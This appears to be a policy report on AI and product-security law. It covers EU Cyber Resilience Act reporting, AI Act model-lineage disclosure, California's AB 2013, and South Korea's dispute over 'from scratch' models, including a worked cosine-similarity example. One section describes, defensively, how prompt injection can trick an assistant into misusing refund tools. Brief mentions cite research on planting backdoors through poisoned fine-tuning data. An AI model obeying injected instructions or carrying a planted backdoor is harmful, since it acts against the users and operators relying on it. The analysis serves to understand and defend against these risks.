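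For most products, manufacturers check their own compliance and sign a declaration, much as American suppliers did. But European authorities can then demand the documents behind the declaration, buy products under a false identity to inspect them, and order a recall. They can also fine a company that breaches the main duties up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

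### Reporting attacks since September 2026

One part of the act, manufacturers' reporting duties, took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). Manufacturers must report both actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect a product's security.

| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
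| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 24 hours of learning of it |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of learning of it | Within 72 hours of learning of it |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or other mitigation becoming available | Within one month of the fuller notification |

Manufacturers use a single online platform that sends each report to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Markovic (2026) confirmed that the platform was running in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*. Manufacturers must also tell the affected users. According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), organisations that support open-source projects must report too, to the extent that they take part in developing the product. Authorities cannot fine small companies for missing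 the 24-hour deadline.

The reporting duty extends to products that were already on sale. The design requirements will not apply until 11 December 2027. *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11*, by the lawyers Ravia and Hammer (2026), still gave that date at the end of August. These requirements will cover an older product only if its maker substantially modifies it from that date on. A washing machine that Pellmore launched in 2026 could therefore stay in use for a decade without having to meet them.

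### How the act counts towards Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but only for high-risk AI systems. An assistant that answers questions about washing machines is unlikely to be high-risk. Software that scores job applicants' CVs usually is, and if a company sells it as a program for customers to install, both laws can apply.

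To spare companies from proving the same thing twice, the EU treats such a product as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if three conditions hold:

- the product meets the security requirements in the Cyber Resilience Act;
- the manufacturer handles vulnerabilities as that act requires;
- the manufacturer's declaration under the act demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 calls for.

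The allowance works in one direction only, so meeting Article 15 does not satisfy the Cyber Resilience Act. It also covers only cybersecurity, so the maker of the CV software would still have to show that its scores were accurate and its system robust. If the maker offered the software purely as a website, which the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover, it would have to meet Article 15 directly.

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) thinks the arrangement gives technical content to the word "cybersecurity", which the AI Act had left open. However, that content comes from a list the EU wrote for all software, and the list does not mention attacks on training. The AI Act's introductory text is meant to fill this gap. According to the European Commission's *Recital 77* page, a manufacturer's risk assessment should consider attempts by outsiders to alter an AI system's use, behaviour or performance.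 The longer extract that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces gives data poisoning as an example. A recital helps people interpret a law but does not itself create a duty, so its effect depends heavily on how seriously assessors take it.

The maker of a product with high-risk AI normally follows the AI Act's assessment procedure for both that law and the Cyber Resilience Act. The EU made an exception for sensitive products, such as password managers, that need a stricter check under the Cyber Resilience Act. They must still go through that check for cybersecurity, even if the AI Act would let the maker assess itself. Without this exception, a company could sometimes have avoided an outside check by adding high-risk AI to its product.

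### The argument over binding duties

The main argument for a legal duty is that buyers cannot easily judge how secure a product is. A retailer choosing between two AI assistants can compare their prices and try out their answers, but it cannot easily tell which company tested its product properly. The careful company has higher costs and may lose the sale. When an attack succeeds, much of the loss falls on customers and other people rather than on the maker. Companies therefore provide less security than informed buyers would want.

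EU lawmakers relied on this reasoning. The first recital of the Cyber Resilience Act names two major problems: products with widespread flaws and inconsistent updates, and users' lack of information. *Understanding the Regulatory Approach of the Cyber Resilience Act* also describes the act as a response to a market failure in the security of connected devices. DSIT's survey of British businesses is consistent with this view, since few of them expected particular security features from AI companies. In the United States, CISA quotes the 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy as saying that "end users bear too great a burden". This is fairly good evidence of a problem, but it does not show that a particular law will solve it.

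Cost is the most obvious objection. CISA and its partners expect lower spending on maintenance and patches to offset the extra development costs in the long term, but they give no figures. Small companies have fewer sales over which to spread the expense, and a fixed duty such as preparing technical documentation takes up a larger share of their time.

Another objection is that companies will fill in forms instead of improving their products. Vought made this complaint about the American system, and the European one could have the same problem because most manufacturers will assess themselves. Inspections and fines should help, but only if companies know about the rules. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey by two open-source organisations in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the act, a larger share than the year before. Greenbone sells security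 products and has an interest in alarming its readers, but it did not conduct the survey.

Rules can also become outdated quickly. The Commission proposed the act in September 2022, the same month the term "prompt injection" came into use, so its drafters almost certainly did not have that attack in mind. They tried to avoid this problem by requiring results, such as an "appropriate level of cybersecurity", rather than specific methods. This should keep the law usable for longer, but it makes it harder for companies to know whether they have done enough. In a paper for Lawfare, Lostri and Sherman ask whether security by design looks different for different products and sizes of company, and what incentives would make companies adopt it. A law can provide incentives more easily than it can define what security by design means for each product and company.

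The case for binding duties looks stronger, because voluntary promises give buyers little of the information they lack, but no results yet confirm this. The Commission has until September 2028 to report on how well the reporting platform works, and until December 2030 to evaluate the whole act.

### Prompt injection and flaws that makers cannot remove

Some security specialists doubt that a product built on a language model can ever be fully secure by design. They base this doubt on a comparison with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is a language for giving databases commands. If a website pastes a visitor's text into such a command, the visitor can add commands of their own and perhaps read or change the entire database. Programmers can now reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text so that the database never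 treats the text as an instruction. CISA and its partners cite SQL injection as a flaw that makers can prevent by giving their developers safe building blocks.

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the NCSC, argued in the NCSC article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two attacks is dangerous, despite their apparent similarity. A language model has no equivalent of the parameterised query, because instructions and data reach it as a single text. Developers can make attacks harder by training the model to favour their instructions or by marking which parts of the text come from outsiders. Neither method creates a firm boundary, so prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection was. Filters that block known phrases are weaker still, because an attacker can reword an order in endless ways.

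David C prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using powers the attacker lacks. The NCSC advises developers to assume that this will sometimes happen and to limit the damage. Like the joint guidelines, David C relies on ordinary software to restrict what the model can do. When a model reads material from someone, its powers should drop to that person's level. While Pellmore's assistant is reading a customer's photograph, for example, it could look up that customer's order and request a refund, but not approve one. Developers should also log the model's actions, because attackers usually need several attempts. If the remaining risk is too high, the company should not use a language model for the task.

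The objection therefore holds against a strict version of secure by design, in which a maker eliminates every known class of flaw. It is weaker against the version the agencies proposed, which requires only reasonable protection. Pellmore cannot stop its assistant from being fooled, but it can decide how much a fooled assistant can do and take responsibility for that decision.

An assistant restrained in this way is less convenient than one that can approve refunds without asking, and a rival might offer the more convenient one to customers who cannot see the danger. David C fears a repeat of what happened with SQL injection, when companies built databases into their websites before dealing with the risk, and a decade of break-ins followed.

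European regulators will have to decide what the law requires here. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, products must reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", which, read literally, could rule out almost any product in which a language model handles text from strangers. But the requirement depends on the manufacturer's risk assessment, and the same list includes duties to limit the ways attackers can get in and to reduce the impact of an incident, which is close to the NCSC's advice. The question could arise before December 2027 through the reporting duty. If criminals began using doctored labels to get refunds through Pellmore's app, the company would have good reason to send a warning within 24 hours. Its final report would be due 14 days after "a corrective or mitigating measure" became available. Removing the assistant's access to the refund tool might be enough, even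 though the model would still be just as vulnerable.

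## Laws that require developers to name the underlying model, 2023 to 2026

The Cyber Resilience Act leaves open whether a manufacturer must list its base model, and customers may never see the list. The EU's AI Act is more direct, and since August 2025 has required some developers to name the model they started from in a public document. This duty depends mainly on how much computing power the developer used to change the earlier model, and a company like Pellmore uses far too little to be covered.

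### How the EU came to regulate models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and built it around the purpose of each AI system, such as sorting job applications. Chatbots like ChatGPT, which appeared in late 2022, have no single purpose. Lenhart, Adams and colleagues describe the negotiators' response in a collection of essays on legal definitions from Aspen Digital. The European Parliament wanted public disclosures for every foundation model, meaning a large model on which others build. The Council, which represents national governments, preferred a code of conduct because it feared that regulation would hold back young European firms. The Commission proposed heavier duties for the most capable models. The three institutions eventually agreed on basic duties for all general-purpose models and further duties for those that pose a "systemic risk".

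A general-purpose model can competently perform many different tasks. Under the rough test in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating point operations (FLOP), which are individual computer calculations, and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data takes about 10²³ FLOP. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times more, the Commission presumes systemic risk unless the provider can persuade it otherwise.

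Since 2 August 2025, a company that puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to:

- keep technical documentation for the regulators;
- give downstream providers the information they need to understand the model and meet their own duties;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training;
- appoint a representative in the EU, if it is based elsewhere.

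Models that were already on the market at that date have until 2 August 2027.

### What regulators and downstream providers learn

Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Oliver and Bommasani (2025) helped to lead the working group that produced its transparency chapter, which they introduce in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The chapter includes a standard form for recording everything the AI Act requires from a company for the first two duties.

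The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* has an entry called "Model dependencies". If a company made its model by modifying or fine-tuning general-purpose models already on the market, it lists their names there, along with the version of any model that has more than one. Otherwise it writes "N/A". This suggests that the company trained the model from scratch, but it could also have started from a model that was never put on the market.

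The form shows who receives each piece of information. Downstream providers should receive theirs without asking, while the regulators have to request theirs and give a legal reason.

| Information about the model | Downstream providers | National authorities | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of the models it was made from | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Broad categories of data source | Yes | Yes | Yes |
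| How the company obtained its data, including any models that generated it | No | Yes | Yes |
| The main steps of training | No | Yes | Yes |
| A hash or other evidence of authenticity | No | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | A range | A range | The figure |
| Computing power used in training | No | Order of magnitude | A more precise figure |

If Pellmore's rented translation service ran on a general-purpose model that its operator had made by fine-tuning another company's, the operator would have to tell Pellmore the name of the earlier model. Pellmore could then ask better questions about the service, but it would have little evidence to check what the operator told it. Evidence that might help, such as the hash and the account of training, goes only to the regulators. The form's sample description of training even begins with "randomly selected weights", which is how a developer would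 say that it started from scratch.

The form is less suited to distilled models. Because distillation copies no weights, a company might not consider a distilled model a modification and might write "N/A". It would still have to describe any models that generated its training data, but downstream providers do not see that entry.

Companies that sign the code also promise to publish a contact address for requests, answer downstream providers within 14 days except in unusual circumstances, and keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's release. Recipients must respect trade secrets. Oliver and Bommasani encourage signatories to consider making some of the information public, but the code does not require it.

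### What the public learns

The summary of training content is the one document that every provider has to publish. It is mainly meant to help people enforce their rights, especially copyright, so most of it concerns data. But the European Commission's (2025) template also has an entry for "Model dependencies", worded much like the one on the confidential form. A company that modified a general-purpose model "already placed on the Union market" must specify which model it modified.

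The European Commission confirms in its guidance on the summary that a company that becomes a provider by modifying someone else's model describes only the content it used for the modification, but should clearly disclose the earlier model's name. This division is sensible because the company cannot describe training it never saw, but it knows which model it downloaded. The company must update the summary every six months if it has trained the model on more data, and sooner if the change is significant.

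For example, the Swiss National AI Institute (2026) entered "N/A" under "Model dependencies" in its summary for Apertus 1.5, a family of language models with 8 billion or 70 billion parameters. Anyone deciding whether to build on Apertus can quickly find the institute's own answer there.

### The one-third threshold

Few companies that build on other people's models will complete that entry. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Below that threshold, the company has none of the duties of a model provider, so it does not have to publish a summary.

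Pellmore's figures show how high the threshold is. Assume that its base model has 8 billion parameters and that the maker trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common estimate is six operations per parameter for each token:

- **Original training:** 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP.
- **Threshold:** one third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP.
- **Pellmore's fine-tuning:** 500,000 conversations of 200 tokens, each used three times, make 300 million tokens, so 6 × 8 billion × 300 million = 1.44 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

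Pellmore used about 1/50,000 of the original computing power. To become a provider, it would have to fine-tune the model on more than 5 trillion tokens, nearly 17,000 times as many as it used.

A modifier may not know how much computing power was used to train the original model, since that figure on the documentation form goes only to regulators. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* says that a company that cannot estimate the figure should use a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP if it does not. For Pellmore, this would lower the threshold from 2.4 × 10²³ to about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, or roughly 700 billion tokens. Its fine-tuning would still fall far below that threshold.

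The threshold rises with the computing power used to train the original model. A company could use 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to modify a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train without becoming a provider. That is more than 12 times the computing power used to train Pellmore's base model, yet the company would not have to tell the public which model it had modified.

The test applies only to companies other than the model's original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, notes that if the original provider trains its own model further, the result counts as the same model however much computing power the training uses. A company that does no training can also become the provider under a different rule. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, this happens when the company brings a model into the EU as part of its own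 system although the model's maker has explicitly excluded use there. Pellmore should therefore check its base model's licence for such an exclusion.

The European Commission defends the threshold as a way to let most developers build on existing models without "excessive regulatory burden". That is a good reason not to demand full documentation from every retailer with a chatbot. Naming the base model takes only one line, though, so concern about burden is a weak reason not to ask for it.

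Computing power is also a poor measure of how much a modification matters. Lenhart and colleagues report that better data or a changed architecture can improve a model without extra computation. The measure is even worse for security, because Souly and colleagues found that a small number of poisoned documents could plant a backdoor during fine-tuning. The guidelines do not bind the courts. The Commission can revise them more easily than the law itself, so it could lower the threshold or separate the naming duty from the other duties.

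### What open-source makers are excused

The maker of an open-source model does not have to keep technical documentation for regulators, inform downstream providers or appoint an EU representative. It has to meet three conditions:

- the licence lets anyone access, use, change and share the model, and the maker does not charge for it;
- the weights, the architecture and information on using the model are public;
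- the model does not pose systemic risk.

An open-weight model does not automatically qualify, because its licence may restrict how people use the weights.

The exemption does not cover the copyright policy or the public summary. If the maker of Pellmore's base model had modified an earlier model heavily enough to pass the threshold, the maker would still have to name that earlier model publicly. Pellmore would have to look up the name, because the maker would have no duty to send Pellmore anything. If the maker's changes had stayed below the threshold, neither Pellmore nor the public would have a right to know which model the maker had started from.

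### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission had no power to enforce providers' duties. WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that, from 2 August 2026, the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to models to evaluate them, order changes and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Compliance with the public summary requirement had been poor until then. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published a summary that followed the template. In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, the campaign group Open Future complained that three major providers had released new models without an adequate summary despite signing the code of practice. It also thought the template was too weak, because companies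 can give broad ranges instead of exact figures.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and downstream providers. Pellmore could use the downstream-provider channel if a supplier refused to say what its model was based on.

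Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models about cybersecurity and safety, and more than 30 companies about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, gave the news site some of the details. The copyright requests went to developers that had not published the training summary or had not answered informal questions. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one and then a fine.

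Virkkunen did not name model lineage as a subject, although a company that has published no summary has also not completed the entry on model dependencies. The European Commission seems to prefer persuasion for now, and in a statement on its new powers it called technical discussions with providers "a first tool of choice". Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, while civil society groups urged EU leaders to back full enforcement.

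More summaries now exist. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin found 80 and scored them for transparency and usefulness, and its *GPAI Training Transparency* reports that many were vague, incomplete or hard to find. The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* points out that the Office will not check whether a particular work was in the training data. A false "N/A" under "Model dependencies" should be easier to investigate than a book left out of the summary, because the Office can demand access to the model and compare it with the one it is suspected to be based on.

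### California's training data law

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists what the summary includes, such as the sources and approximate size of the data, any copyrighted or personal material, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and the use of synthetic data. The list does not include the name of a base model. A developer that trained a model on another model's answers would have to mention synthetic data, which might give readers a clue about distillation.

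According to Shen and colleagues, legislators weakened the first version of the bill after industry groups objected that its terms were vague and that it threatened trade secrets. The revised bill required "a high-level summary" of the datasets instead of "a description", and developers no longer had to give exact numbers of data points.

In response, OpenAI posted a few general sentences, and Google posted a short statement covering all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every item. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forces the company to speak and to give up trade secrets.

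| Rule | Who must disclose | Who receives it | Does it cover the base model's name? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU documentation | Providers of general-purpose models, except most open-source ones | Downstream providers; regulators on request | Yes | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU public summary | All providers of general-purpose models | Everyone | Yes | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
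| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI | Everyone | No | $2,500 per violation |

The Californian penalty comes from the state's general unfair competition law, because AB 2013 has no penalty of its own and assigns no agency to enforce it. Shen and colleagues argue that a developer could rationally decide to break AB 2013, because an honest disclosure might help a copyright owner sue it for far more than $2,500.

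### Whether disclosure works

Shen and colleagues, all at Stanford University, doubt that laws like these achieve much, though they do not oppose transparency. One of them, Rishi Bommasani, helped lead the group behind the EU's documentation form and is the first named author of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose. Its first edition, in 2023, included ten indicators about data, such as its size, its composition and whether it contained copyrighted or personal material. The index makes companies easy to compare, but Shen's team objects that it is unclear what a better score on each indicator is meant to achieve.

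They make the same complaint about legislation and identify three common fallacies. The first is a gap between what legislators want and what their laws require. For example, a novelist who wants to know whether a company trained on her book learns nothing from a statement that the data "may include" copyrighted material. She needs a yes or no answer about her book, and no current law gives her a way to get one.

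The second gap is between the duty to disclose and its enforcement. Legislators often compare AI disclosures to nutrition labels, a comparison that Shen's team thinks should worry them. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration randomly sampled products and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Claims about training data are harder to check than vitamin content because a model can learn from a text without repeating it.

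Finally, an accurate disclosure may change nothing, because readers may not understand it or may have no better product to choose. Companies may also find it easy to comply by disclosing more than is useful. When American food makers had to declare sesame as an allergen, more of them began to list it as an ingredient, since they were unlikely to be penalized for declaring too much. An AI company could similarly list thousands of data sources without saying which ones mattered.

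Shen and colleagues wrote about data, and their argument is less convincing for base models. The name of a base model is short and has a clear use. If someone found a backdoor in the model under Pellmore's assistant, retailers that had licensed the assistant would know at once to ask about it. Regulators have a better chance of testing a claim about the base model, at least for copied weights, and there are usually other models to choose from. Most shoppers would never read the notice, but that matters less if security staff, journalists and researchers do. Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosures for such intermediaries instead of for consumers.

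Naming the base model does not show whether it is safe, and the NCSC warned that it can help attackers. One way to reduce that risk is to give the name only to the government. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed national registers of the most advanced models, in which developers would record details such as the provenance of their training data and the computing power used for training and retraining. Governments would keep the sensitive entries confidential, fine companies that failed to register, and require anyone using such a model to check that it was on the register. The paper noted that the EU, the United States and China had begun limited monitoring of AI development. A confidential register would help a government trace the products affected by a flaw, but Pellmore's customers would depend on the government to warn them.

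AI companies object most forcefully that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. In its lawsuit, xAI called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that would show competitors how it trains its models. Disclosure could hurt a company that has a better way of choosing data, though xAI also has an obvious interest in keeping copyright owners from learning what data it used. The objection is weaker for lineage, because a rival would learn almost nothing from a base model's name about how to fine-tune it. The company may lose its reputation for having built the model itself, or lose customers who discover that they could download something similar for free, but neither is a trade secret in the sense of a valuable method.

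*AI Model Facts*, an essay by Perault, is mainly about the burden of disclosure rules on small companies. It comes from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups and would benefit from lighter rules for them. Perault argues that a startup has to take people away from its product to comply, and that different rules in 50 states would make this worse. He also thinks that many mandates would violate the First Amendment. Federal judges have struck down California disclosure rules that made technology companies give opinions on disputed subjects, but the government has more freedom to require companies to disclose commercial information that is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not too burdensome to provide.

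As an alternative, Perault proposes a short fact sheet for each base model that gives details such as its release date, the languages it supports, its scores on standard tests and where its maker is headquartered. Companies that fine-tune an open-source base model would be exempt, because they are "not well-positioned" to explain how its maker trained it.

That is true of the model's training but not of its name, because Pellmore knows which model it downloaded. Perault accepts that a law could require downstream developers to state facts they know. A requirement to name the base model would also pass his constitutional test more easily than most of the mandates he criticises, since the name is a plain fact that takes almost no effort to state.

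The exemption would defeat one of the fact sheet's purposes. Perault includes the headquarters because some people might prefer an American model to a Chinese one, or the reverse. But if a Californian startup fine-tuned a Chinese model, it would either publish no fact sheet or give its own address.

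## What counts as built from scratch, and how copied weights are detected, 2025 to 2026

Disclosure rules such as the EU's rely on developers to say truthfully which model they started from. To check this, a regulator needs to know what counts as a new model and how to tell whether one model's weights came from another's. South Korea faced both questions in January 2026, when it had to decide which companies had used public money to build a model of their own.

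### The Korean programme

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT launched a competition in 2025 to build independent foundation models, partly to make the country less dependent on foreign AI. It chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, NC AI, Upstage, SK Telecom and LG AI Research, and planned to eliminate the weaker ones in stages. The ministry wanted models that reached 95% of the performance of the world's leading ones, according to AJP's *Korea's indigenous AI model project faces debate over use of open-source components* (2026). In *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), Upstage acknowledges support from the programme's computing and data tracks.

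The call for proposals required a model developed in Korea from design to pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. A foreign model that a team had only fine-tuned did not qualify. The model also had to be free of licensing problems involving other companies' models. However, AJP reports that some participants saw no explicit requirement to build every component from scratch.

In early January, about a week before the first results were due, the ministry told The Asia Business Daily that it had set no specific criteria for "from scratch". An official said there was no global standard and that "Where an AI model begins is an abstract concept". The joint guidelines of 2023 had also used the phrase without defining it, but they attached no consequences to it, whereas a team in Korea could lose its place in the competition for failing to meet it.

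### The accusations

The teams presented their models on 30 December 2025, and critics soon accused three of them of borrowing from Chinese companies.

| Team | What critics said it had borrowed | The team's reply | The ministry's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstage | Weights and inference code from Zhipu AI | It had trained the model from random weights, and the code was separate from the model | Passed, with criticism of how it credited its references |
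| SK Telecom | Inference code linked to DeepSeek | The code was separate from the model | Passed, with the same criticism |
| Naver Cloud | An image encoder, with its weights, from Alibaba's Qwen | It had used the encoder but could replace it with its own | Eliminated |

Inference code runs a finished model and contains nothing the model learned in training. The licences for the code in question allowed anyone to use and change it with attribution. The accusations about weights were more serious.

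Ko Suk-hyun, who runs Sionic AI, accused Upstage of fine-tuning Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air instead of training its own Solar Open 100B. KoreaTechDesk reports that Ko compared the two models' normalisation layers, which keep the numbers passing through a model within a stable range, and found a cosine similarity of 96.8%. On 2 January, Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, held a public session to show the company's training logs and checkpoints. Kim said Ko's comparison was like accusing one English dictionary of copying another because both contained the same alphabet.

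Naver did not dispute where its encoder came from. AJP identifies the source as Qwen 2.5-VL 32B and reports a cosine similarity of 99.5% between the two encoders' weights. Naver told The Asia Business Daily that the encoder was only an "optic nerve" for the model's brain and that it had chosen a standard component to make the whole model more stable. Critics replied that the encoder also helps decide which parts of an image matter. Industry sources said the encoder made up about 12% of the model's parameters.

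The two percentages look similar, but the one for Naver is much stronger evidence of copying.

### Why cosine similarity can mislead

To calculate cosine similarity, an analyst writes each set of weights as a long list of numbers, called a vector. For vectors u and v, the formula is:

cosine similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The numerator is the dot product of u and v, found by multiplying the entries in matching positions and adding the results. The denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths, each of which is the square root of the sum of the vector's squared entries. The fraction equals 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

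The measure can mislead when the numbers in both vectors have an average well above zero. This is common in normalisation layers, because developers usually set their weights to 1 before training starts. Take two tiny layers with four weights each:

- u = (1.2, 0.8, 1.2, 0.8)
- v = (1.2, 1.2, 0.8, 0.8)

The dot product is 1.44 + 0.96 + 0.96 + 0.64 = 4.00. Each vector's squared entries add up to 4.16, so the product of the lengths is also 4.16. The cosine similarity is 4.00 / 4.16, or about 0.96. But knowing which weights are above average in u doesn't help you predict which are above average in v.

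Pearson correlation avoids this problem by subtracting each vector's average first. That leaves (0.2, −0.2, 0.2, −0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, −0.2, −0.2), whose dot product is zero, so the correlation is zero too.

The same thing happens with thousands of weights. Two unrelated vectors whose entries average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, have a cosine similarity of about 1 / (1 + 0.2²), or 0.96. A standard deviation of about 0.18 would give Ko's 96.8%. Unrelated layers could therefore easily produce the same figure, though this does not prove that Upstage's layers were independent of Zhipu's.

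*solar vs glm*, a later analysis from the accuser's side, used correlation instead. A model derived from GLM had a correlation of about 1.0 with it, while Phi, an independent model, had a correlation of about 0.02. It concluded that normalisation layers alone could not settle whether one model came from another. Ko's side apologised after the public session revealed errors in the statistics, according to The Asia Business Daily.

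Upstage also said that only 0.0004% of its model's parameters exactly matched those in Zhipu's model. This is weaker evidence than Upstage's logs, because further training can slightly change most of a model's weights, so a heavily fine-tuned copy might also have few exact matches.

A shared average is unlikely to explain the score for Naver's encoder, because most of an encoder's weights are in large matrices, where they usually average close to zero. Two unrelated vectors of this kind with a million entries typically have a cosine similarity within a few thousandths of zero. In *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), a compressed copy of the language model Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. A score of 99.5% across a whole encoder is therefore very strong evidence of copying. An exact copy would score 100%, so the analysts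 may have compared Naver's encoder with a slightly different version of Qwen's, or Naver may have altered the weights slightly.

### Naver's elimination

The ministry announced its decision on 15 January 2026. LG AI Research came first with 90.2 points out of 100, against an average of 79.7 for the five teams. NC AI did not reach the required benchmark performance. Naver did, but the ministry eliminated it for lack of originality.

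Digital Today lists three criteria that the ministry applied:

- it did not accept a foreign model that a team had merely fine-tuned;
- it did not accept encoder weights from outside that a team had left frozen, meaning that it had not reset them or trained them further;
- it required teams to develop the model themselves from scratch, from design to pre-training.

Under the ministry's legal and ethical test, a model also had to be free of outside licensing constraints and comply openly with open-source licences, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*. A panel of ten outside specialists examined the teams' technical reports and training logs.

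Naver had stated in its technical report that it used the existing weights for its video and audio encoders. Vice minister Ryu Je-myung said the company should have reset the weights completely and rebuilt them with data it had obtained itself. Naver later explained that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed ones were a small part of the model. The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) reports that the ministry did not consider this explanation because it arrived after judging had begun. Ryu said that, to his knowledge, Naver had not asked about the encoders beforehand. Naver accepted the decision and did not reapply.

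Pellmore would have failed this test twice, because of its fine-tuned language model and its borrowed image encoder.

### Was the rule clear and sensible?

The rule did not make clear whether a company that had fine-tuned a borrowed encoder would pass. In the ministry's briefing, as translated in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project as Naver Cloud Fails to* (2026), Ryu said the problem was that Naver had left the borrowed weights frozen. That suggests a team could start with someone else's encoder and train it further. But Ryu also said that teams had to reset the weights, which would rule this out.

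The ministry's demand for a self-developed design was also hard to apply. The Asia Business Daily's *Reference Allowed"... Government Proposes a Compromise* reports that none of the five models had an entirely independent design. An industry representative thought that all five teams had started from Chinese architectures. The ministry still found that every team except Naver had met the design requirement, so in practice it judged the teams much more strictly on weights than on architecture.

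This distinction makes sense because an architecture is a plan that researchers publish and others improve, while weights contain the results of expensive training. Ryu said the ministry encouraged the use of open-source work but did not want teams "free-riding on someone else's training experience". A frozen encoder would not help if the aim was to give Korean engineers practice in training large models.

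If the aim was control, the rule is harder to defend. Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University, told Digital Today that what matters is the right to modify and run a model independently. Naver had that right because Alibaba had released the encoder under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Alibaba cannot revoke the licence for versions already released under it as long as users follow its conditions, although critics worried that the company might change the terms. Seong-yeop Lee of Korea University supported the decision, arguing that a model meant for critical national infrastructure should not carry a risk of technological dependence.

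Security only partly justifies the rule. A licence does not protect Naver from a backdoor in borrowed weights, and training its own encoder would have removed that risk. But Souly and colleagues showed that a team that trains from scratch can still pick up a backdoor from poisoned data.

### The second round

The ministry promised to clarify the rule, perhaps by awarding points according to how much of the training a team had done itself. On 27 January, a senior official said teams could use open models as references but had to prove they had done the work themselves, from design to pre-training, with evidence such as loss logs. The ministry still had not released detailed criteria when the second round began. Developers complained to Digital Today that they had to start building without knowing which components might disqualify them.

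The ministry had consulted the industry on the criteria by June, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Can the Four Dokpamo Challengers Overcome Originality Controversy and Surge Ahead?* But public reports of the second round do not include a revised definition.

Motif Technologies, a startup that emphasised its own architecture, joined the three remaining teams. The ministry eliminated it on 18 August 2026, even though it had the best result of the four on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from several AI benchmarks. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif 3 scored 47 and ranked tenth in the world. But benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points, expert assessments for 35 and users' ratings for 25, and the ministry said Motif had done worse than the others on usability. Originality therefore does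 not seem to have decided this round.

The three remaining teams will receive about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in the second half of 2026, up from around 768. In June, the ministry planned to choose the final two teams in February 2027. In August, it had not yet settled the scoring for the third round.

### Testing for a common origin

The Upstage dispute showed that a similarity score means little unless you know what unrelated models would score. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to calculate this. The method tests whether two models started training from separate sets of random weights.

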